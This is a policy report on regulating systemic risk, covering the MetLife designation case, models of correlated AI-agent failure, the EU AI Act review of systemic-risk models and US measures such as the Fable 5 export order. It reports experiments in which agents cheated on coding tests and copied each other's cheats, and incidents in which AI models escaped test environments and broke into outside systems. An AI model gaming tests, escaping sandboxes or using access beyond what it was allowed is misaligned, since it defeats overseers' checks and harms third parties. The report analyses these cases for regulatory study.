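The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of American financial regulators. The council could place a company that wasn't a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. The law firm Paul Weiss lists four companies that the council designated: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. MetLife was the only one of the four that sued over its designation.

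The council had studied MetLife for over a year, received more than 21,000 pages from it and voted 9–1 for designation. In March 2016 federal judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the decision in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016). The council had said in its own guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and studied only the effects. It had also added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without estimating what they would lose. Collyer objected that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". The council had also refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

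MetLife wanted the council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, the assets that creditors could keep if MetLife didn't pay. The council replied that creditors might sell the collateral quickly and drag down its price, endangering others. That argument was reasonable, but the council never supported it by estimating how far prices would fall.

The government announced an appeal within days, according to Dechert's *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, but dropped it in 2018 under a new administration. By the end of that year, the council had also released the other three companies from designation. AIG and GE Capital had shrunk a great deal by then, so designation may have done some good.

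The procedure has kept changing since. In 2019 the council decided to look first at risky activities across the industry and to designate a company only as a fallback, after weighing the costs and the likelihood of distress. In 2023 it removed those requirements. A proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would restore them and add a stricter definition of a threat. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes that the tests of cost and likelihood are consistent with the MetLife ruling. Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who spoke in favor of the proposal, had worked on MetLife's case as a private lawyer, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

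The council could have avoided part of its defeat by following its own guidance or explaining why it had changed its mind. The likelihood test is a more serious problem because very large insurers rarely fail, which leaves little evidence for estimating the chance that one will. A regulator that must make this estimate may be unable to act until a crisis is under way. The Basel score is cruder, but it depends on reported figures and a public cut-off, which leave less to argue about in court.

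A law that let an agency designate "systemically important" AI developers would invite the same lawsuits. The agency would have to predict a kind of damage that had never happened, and the company would have excellent lawyers and a strong reason to fight. Congress could make designations easier to defend in court by naming measurable triggers and stating whether the agency must weigh costs and the likelihood of damage.

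### Many agents built on one model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the mathematics of financial crises to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as making payments or changing software. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity. They start with a large group of agents that all run on one foundation model, such as Larkspur. Each agent causes some ordinary harm independently of the others. Occasionally, a flaw in the shared model, a bad update or a universal attack affects all of them at once.

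Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst fraction *t* of years. Let *μ* be the average ordinary harm per agent in a year, *p* the yearly chance of the shared failure, and *M* the harm that failure does per agent. If *p* is no larger than *t*, expected shortfall per agent approaches *Mp/t + μ* as the group grows.

Suppose ordinary harm averages $1,000 per agent, and a shared failure has a 1% yearly chance of doing $1 million of harm per agent. In the worst 5% of years, the average harm is about $201,000 per agent, because a fifth of those years include the shared failure. Without the shared failure, it would be close to $1,000. Adding agents makes the ordinary harm per agent vary less from year to year, but it doesn't reduce the $200,000 that the shared failure adds. A regulator could use this average to measure the difference between the earlier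 independent and shared cases across a whole market.

Failures can also pass from agent to agent. If each agent has links to *c* others on average, and a failure crosses each link with probability *q*, how far it spreads depends on whether *cq* is above 1. With ten links and an 8% chance of crossing each, *cq* is 0.8, and a failure reaches about five agents on average before it dies out. With a 12% chance, *cq* is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 31% of all agents. A small change in *q* can therefore greatly change how far failures spread. Dividing the agents into ten isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one group to about 3% of all agents, though an attacker could start one in every group.

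Nagaraj and Lee show that using several different models isn't always enough to prevent correlated behaviour. If agents copy one another more when conditions are bad, they will act alike even if no two of them run the same model. Traders at different firms can start a panic in much the same way.

Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring can't reduce the part of the risk that is both shared and irreversible, so only prevention will work. This follows almost directly from their assumption that no check can catch an irreversible action before it takes effect, but in practice a bank can hold a large payment for an hour while somebody checks it. The conclusion is a good reason to add such delays where possible, and it is strongest for actions that nobody can delay. They chose all their numbers for illustration, and estimating the real ones is the main problem they leave open.

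### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some evidence on how failures spread comes from experiments on reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The experiments covered six frontier models, but most agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions forbade code that fooled the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete.

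When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file that listed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they could see no one else's work, so group size doesn't explain this.

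In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread to 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file. Warnings helped more if they came early. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

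These results come from one narrow kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also did not always last, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. The findings still matter for regulation because a reviewer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have seen a model that seldom cheated.

These results also complicate the case for using a variety of models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. On this task, a population running only Opus 5.5 would probably have behaved better than a mixture of all six models. A cap on each model's market share would reduce the damage from a shared flaw, but it could also push some firms towards a worse model.

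### What would an AI stress test measure?

Regulators calculate the results of a bank stress test because they can't cause a recession to observe its effects. An AI regulator could run a real experiment by copying the agents that a thousand firms have built on Larkspur, connecting them in a closed environment as they are connected in real life, and introducing a fault. The agents might still notice the test, but Vaid's networks show that the method is practical on a small scale.

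The regulator would want to know how many agents failed at once, how many more failed because of their links to others, and how quickly anyone noticed. It would also compare the harm the agents could do in an hour with the harm the firms could prevent or undo in the same time. If Larkspur's agents could make 50,000 wrong payments an hour and staff could check 2,000, most of the wrong payments would go through even if the monitors worked perfectly. Nagaraj and Lee suggest comparing such a count with a separate forecast based on past incidents and a few general measures, such as how often people check the agents' work. If the two disagreed, one of them would probably be missing a way that failures spread.

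Another scenario should be the sudden withdrawal of Larkspur. Each firm may have a sensible plan to switch to the same rival model, but if the rival has spare capacity for only 200 firms, the other 800 plans will fail. The same problem arises when twenty banks plan to sell the same bonds, and a regulator who reads the plans one at a time would miss it.

The comparison with banking is weakest on the remedy. The 2009 test measured the shortage of capital as a single number, $75 billion, and the obvious cure was to raise more. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI has no equivalent of capital, for three reasons. Harms such as leaked medical records and wrong payments have no common unit. Protections aren't interchangeable, since extra staff to review payments can't restore deleted data. Some harm is irreversible, so no reserve can make up for it afterwards.

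They overstate this a little. Spare computing capacity would work much like capital in an outage, and money can compensate people for wrong payments. But neither would help after an agent had published a dangerous secret. A failed AI test would therefore lead to several kinds of repair, such as fewer links between agents, tighter limits on what they can do, or a delay before certain actions. Each would make the agents less useful, and the government couldn't lend a firm any of them in an emergency, the way it could lend capital in 2009.

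Regulators also have no standard record of which firms use which AI models, what the firms' agents are allowed to do, or what the firms would switch to. Banks, by contrast, regularly report their assets and debts in a standard form, so a supervisor can add them up and see who owes what to whom. Darius and colleagues caution that a financial collapse has a structure that probably won't recur in other fields, so a regulator shouldn't simply reuse the banks' forms. It could start by requiring large users in important industries to report which models they depend on, for what, and what they would use instead. Without that information, it wouldn't know which agents to copy for the test or how to connect them.

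## How does the European Union review AI models with systemic risk?

In the European Union, a developer can release a frontier model without anyone's permission, but it must first assess the model's systemic risks and reduce them to a level it can defend as acceptable. The European Commission can intervene if it disagrees with the developer's judgment. The procedure is therefore a form of management-based regulation, although the Commission can also take a model off the market.

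Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025, turns these duties into detailed steps. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and can expect more questions about how they do so.

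### Larkspur's path to the European market

Suppose Larkspur's developer has signed the Code and plans to train the model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the EU's threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer knows this from planning the training run, so the Commission should hear about Larkspur before the model is finished. The developer may argue that Larkspur poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when no one has notified it.

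The developer then needs a framework, its policy for managing systemic risk. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the relevant part of the Code, requires the developer to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The framework defines tiers of risk, explains which safeguards each tier needs, and forecasts when the developer's models will reach the next tier. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy but doesn't have to approve it.

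Next, the developer works out which systemic risks Larkspur could pose. The Code always requires it to assess four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, such as making it much easier to build a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

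The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For example, it might consider whether Larkspur could make lending unfair across Europe, but could conclude that this risk isn't systemic and stop assessing it.

For each risk it identifies, the developer describes how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity, either as numbers or in words such as "moderate". The tests must try to bring out the model's full abilities and allow for the possibility that it hides them. Independent outside evaluators usually have to test the model too. The developer can skip this if the model is no more dangerous than another model that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified.

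The developer then decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. Suppose its framework has a tier for models that could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and Larkspur reaches that tier. The developer can't release Larkspur yet. It might add filters or limit access to vetted customers, and then it must assess the risk again. The developer may release Larkspur if the remaining risk is acceptable under its own criteria.

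The Code requires the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that a company shouldn't put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous. The Code has no such rule, because a dangerous capability may be acceptable if the safeguards are good enough.

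Finally, the developer writes a Model Report, which resembles a safety case. It explains why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong, and it includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. The AI Office should receive the report by the day of release. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it gives its reasons for going ahead in an interim report. If customers have 100 million conversations a day with Larkspur, they could have about two billion before the Office receives the full test results.

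The developer must update the report if something, such as a new capability or an incident, seriously undermines the report's reasoning. It may also have to report an incident separately within days. If the developer changes Larkspur in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must normally send a new report at least every six months.

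### What the Commission can do if it disagrees

| Stage | What the developer decides | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Whether to contest the label | Reject the argument, or designate a model nobody reported |
| Framework | The risk tiers and safeguards | Read the framework and ask questions |
| Analysis | Which tests to run and what they mean | Demand the evidence or evaluate the model itself |
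| Release | Whether the risks are acceptable | Seek safeguards, a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Updates | Whether its reasoning still holds | Demand more information or open a new evaluation |

Three articles of the Act set out the Commission's powers over developers. Under Article 91, it can request a developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to check compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*). If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts (RGPD, *Article 92*). The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*).

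The third article, *Article 93*, lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with the Act, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can request safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but the clause on withdrawal doesn't mention an evaluation. The clause on compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. A developer that received an order would probably argue about these gaps in court.

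The Commission may not need to go that far, because it can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". These talks are quicker than a formal case, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the Office asked for enough.

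The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

If Larkspur's developer has $20 billion in annual sales, its maximum fine is $600 million. That is much less than the $10 billion failure in the earlier example would cost, but the Commission can impose the fine before any failure occurs. The developer in that example refused to pay $30 million a year for a fix because it expected to save only $10 million a year. If skipping the fix also brought a 1 in 30 chance each year of the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $20 million a year, which would make up the difference. A fine too small to cover the harm can therefore still make a developer more careful, but only if the Commission has a reasonable chance of noticing the problem.

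### Enforcement since August 2026

The systemic-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

Another law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's main duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The reasons included late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. So for now, few rules about a model's use supplement the review of the model itself. Larkspur's developer already has to assess the model, but the bank that uses it to judge borrowers doesn't yet have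 to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

The Commission gained its new powers just after a serious incident. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They did this to cheat on their own evaluation, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* explains that a testing partner had mistakenly given Claude real internet access, and that Claude used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

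In late August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Some requests concerned copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, and others safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

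On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the escapes. Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It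 also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI had both replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined anyone or restricted a model.

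Any case may depend on whether the Act covers the escapes at all. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The Act exempts some research and development before a model reaches the market, and these incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling it, and Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption should be harder to use if the model was already on sale. If the companies successfully argue that the Act does not cover the escapes, the procedure will have a serious gap before release.

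### Can 36 people check the developers' work?

In July 2026, the unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 staff, according to Stan. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for 100 staff in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Christoph cites an estimate by the think tank Pour Demain that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 people by 2030.

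The chairs expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. If it were ten, 36 people would amount to fewer than four per company. If each company released a model every seven weeks, as Anthropic did in the autumn of 2026, the unit would receive about 74 Model Reports a year, plus the updates. It could probably read them all but repeat the tests in only a few. The chairs also recommended higher pay and faster hiring, since developers and Britain's AISI compete for the same people.

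The number of companies may grow as well. In the same 2025 statement, the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, also consider capabilities, or make it easier for developers to contest the systemic-risk label. Raising the threshold would save staff time, but it would also miss more of the capable models that developers now train with less computing.

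Staff matter more than they would if the Code set fixed limits, because so much depends on the developers' own judgement. In November, Pour Demain, two other organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Uuk reports that the signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results independently. The AI Office has other sources of information, including a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for firms that build on the models. These could reveal a false statement, but they are less likely to reveal an honest mistake in a test.

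### Harms that involve more than one model

Hacker and colleagues think systemic risk can arise at four levels. First, one widely used model can fail. Second, several models can fail together because their developers built them in similar ways. Third, a model can combine with a platform, as when the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of people without their consent on the social network X. Fourth, a model can become part of an institution such as a police force. Hacker and colleagues argue that the AI Act's focus on the most advanced models leaves out large-scale discrimination and interactions between agents. They add that a model can lose its systemic-risk label when better models appear, even if just as many people depend on it.

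The Code already addresses part of this criticism. Its list of possible sources of systemic risk includes the number of users, interactions with other AI systems, and collusion or conflict between models. It also requires developers to test a model in the way they expect people to use it. If Larkspur's customers will run the model in teams of agents, testing one agent alone shouldn't be enough. Testing agents together would help with the problem in Vaid's experiments, where agents that seldom cheated alone usually copied a teammate's successful cheat.

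The procedure may not respond to growth in a model's use. If the number of firms using Larkspur rose from 1,000 to 10,000 while the model stayed the same, a failure could do at least ten times as much damage. The developer must update its report if a change in use seriously undermines its reasons for calling the risk acceptable, but the developer itself judges whether that has happened. The six-month update may not cover the change either, because the Code waives that update when the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources are unchanged.

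Critics also complain that fundamental rights are missing from the Code's list of four risks that developers must always assess. Discrimination isn't on the list, for example, so a developer can decide that it isn't a systemic risk of its model. However, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among the risks that developers must address. This suggests that the Commission reads the duties more broadly than the Code's list, though it hasn't yet tested that reading in a case.

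For models on large platforms, the EU relies partly on the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's preamble presumes that a platform's risk assessment under that law also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties, unless a significant new systemic risk appears. Hacker and colleagues think this approach can work only if the assessment considers the model and the platform together. Testing Grok alone, for instance, wouldn't show how far X would spread Grok's pictures.

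The hardest case for the procedure is a flaw that several developers' models share. Suppose 500 firms use Larkspur and another 500 use a rival model, and both developers trained on the same faulty data. Both models would fail together, affecting all 1,000 firms, but neither developer could know this without seeing the other's training data. Each might therefore reasonably state in its Model Report that a failure would affect 500 firms, which could switch to the other model.

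The AI Office receives both reports, so it could find the shared flaw by asking every developer the same questions about data, customers and spare capacity and comparing the answers, though the Code doesn't require it to. If it found the flaw, it could ask the developers to fix their models, but Articles 91 to 93 give it no power to make the 1,000 firms keep a backup. A bank supervisor might be able to require one from the banks if the AI Office told it about the flaw.

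## Who can stop the release of an AI model in the United States?

As of December 2026, Congress has given no American agency a written power to take a dangerous AI model off the market, and no federal law requires developers to ask permission before releasing one. The European Commission does have such a power. State laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly require disclosure and incident reports, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary.

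In June 2026 the US government took two Anthropic models off the market by applying export control law to people who use AI over the internet. Anthropic obeyed the same day and could not fully restore access for 18 days. The Commerce Department can therefore stop a release in practice, at least if the developer doesn't resist, although it is doubtful that the law allows this.

### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

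Ten days before that order, on 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which set up a review of models that are good at hacking. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks, decides which models meet that threshold after consulting other officials.

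If the developer of Larkspur, the imaginary frontier model from earlier sections, wants to take part, it first asks the government whether Larkspur is covered. If Larkspur is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners can then use Larkspur to find and fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

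If officials discover that Larkspur can break into banks' computers, they can ask the developer to delay its release, but the order gives them no power to require a delay. Its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance before release. The section does not ban licensing, since agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws. The order also gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

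The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short. The criteria are narrow in at least one respect, because under the order, officials measure only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help somebody make a biological weapon would fall outside the review.

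The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework for the review on time, but it refused to describe its contents. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the threshold and the tests, but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government doesn't have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

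Some details have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that the framework doesn't clearly define either term. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, they would keep it in a secure environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access. Limiting employees' access would help with the problem of companies using powerful models internally before release, which most procedures neglect.

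Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework, even though review before release matters most for them. A developer can switch off a closed model if someone finds a danger later, but nobody can recall every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Nolan adds that some companies worry customers will prefer closed models because the government has "approved" them.

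### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

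At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company now needed a licence to export or transfer the two models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even its own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

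The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, as Anthropic complained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials had described the evidence only orally. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It added that recalling models for such findings would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer.

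Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the technique's results. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check the claim fairly easily. If the claim is right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

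The legal basis for the order was also weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, a confidential way to tell one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One is a regulation about military-intelligence uses by parties from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other is a statute allowing interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

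Both provisions apply only to exports, and using a model over the internet may not count as one. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But a user of Fable 5 only sends questions and gets answers, and never sees the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and it had decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as an export.

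The government's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. They can do this by "distillation", which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. However, a close analogy in the export rules favours Anthropic. Giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Export control experts quoted in a Reuters report in the Miami Herald also doubted that the rules reach remote access. Legion Legaltech, a customer, made a similar argument in a lawsuit it filed on 23 June.

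### How the order ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter supporting Anthropic within two days. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent the Commerce Department twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same capability, and whether the department had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would end the restriction and who would decide.

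Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the Amazon technique. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress".

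On 30 June the department withdrew the order entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they would reach people who shouldn't have them. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including proactively looking for security problems.

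Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious misuse quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Four weeks earlier, the executive order had asked companies to give much the same access voluntarily. After June, developers deciding whether to join the voluntary review knew what the government might do to a company that displeased it.

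The order got a reported flaw fixed in under three weeks, but the flaw was not serious, so this is not a good example of emergency regulation. A shutdown can itself be a systemic event if many firms depend on the model, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few could have.

### GPT-5.6 and the missing rules

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was slowed, but the model was not shut down. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes a two-week rollout with limited access. She thinks the process that summer had no legal basis and rested only on government pressure and the companies' likely judgement that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

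She proposes judging any such review by whether a developer, a customer or a member of Congress could find out what the rules are, and neither case does well on that test.

| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None for choosing these two models | None |
| Time limit | None announced; lasted 18 days | Two weeks, with no rule for when the clock started or what happened when it ran out |
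| Reasons | No details in the letter; some evidence given orally | No duty to give any |
| Appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | None defined |

Appealing was harder than it appears in the table, because Congress has exempted export control decisions from much of ordinary administrative procedure law. For GPT-5.6, there was no formal decision to challenge.

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that publishing the tests would help adversaries. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but she notes that export rules for encryption long used published limits, such as key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. An AI regulator could similarly publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review without publishing the test questions. Larkspur's developer could then plan for a review before it finished training the model.

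De Mooy also wants a maximum review period. Once it ends, the developer could release the model unless the government names a legal power to block the release and explains why it is doing so. Officials would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes and give their reasons in writing. These rules would make it possible to tell a security decision from a political favour, though they wouldn't improve the tests.

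### Four proposals for a better system

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a permanent system in *Policy on the AI Exponential* two days before his company received the order. He compares frontier models to aircraft and argues for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Models above a compute threshold would undergo mandatory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

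In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposes an AI regulator similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The regulator would have independent experts on its board and get most of its money from industry. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, including foreign and open ones, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

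OpenAI's plan, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", would make testing compulsory without giving anyone a veto over release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would be responsible for the tests. CAISI could recommend safeguards, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) examines the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

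A fourth approach is to license private evaluators. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this "regulatory markets". The government sets the result it wants, licenses private organisations to check for it, and requires each developer to hire one. Amodei mentions this as one way to run his system. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would also use it. In the version summarised by Rep. Trahan's office (*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier with continuous access to their records. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

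| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | Who can block | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A government agency or authorised private evaluators | Left open in his essay | The government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| Hassabis | A standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Mostly industry | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Failure to pass the tests |
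| OpenAI | CAISI | The government, with developers paying for annual audits | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The developer that hires the verifier | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |

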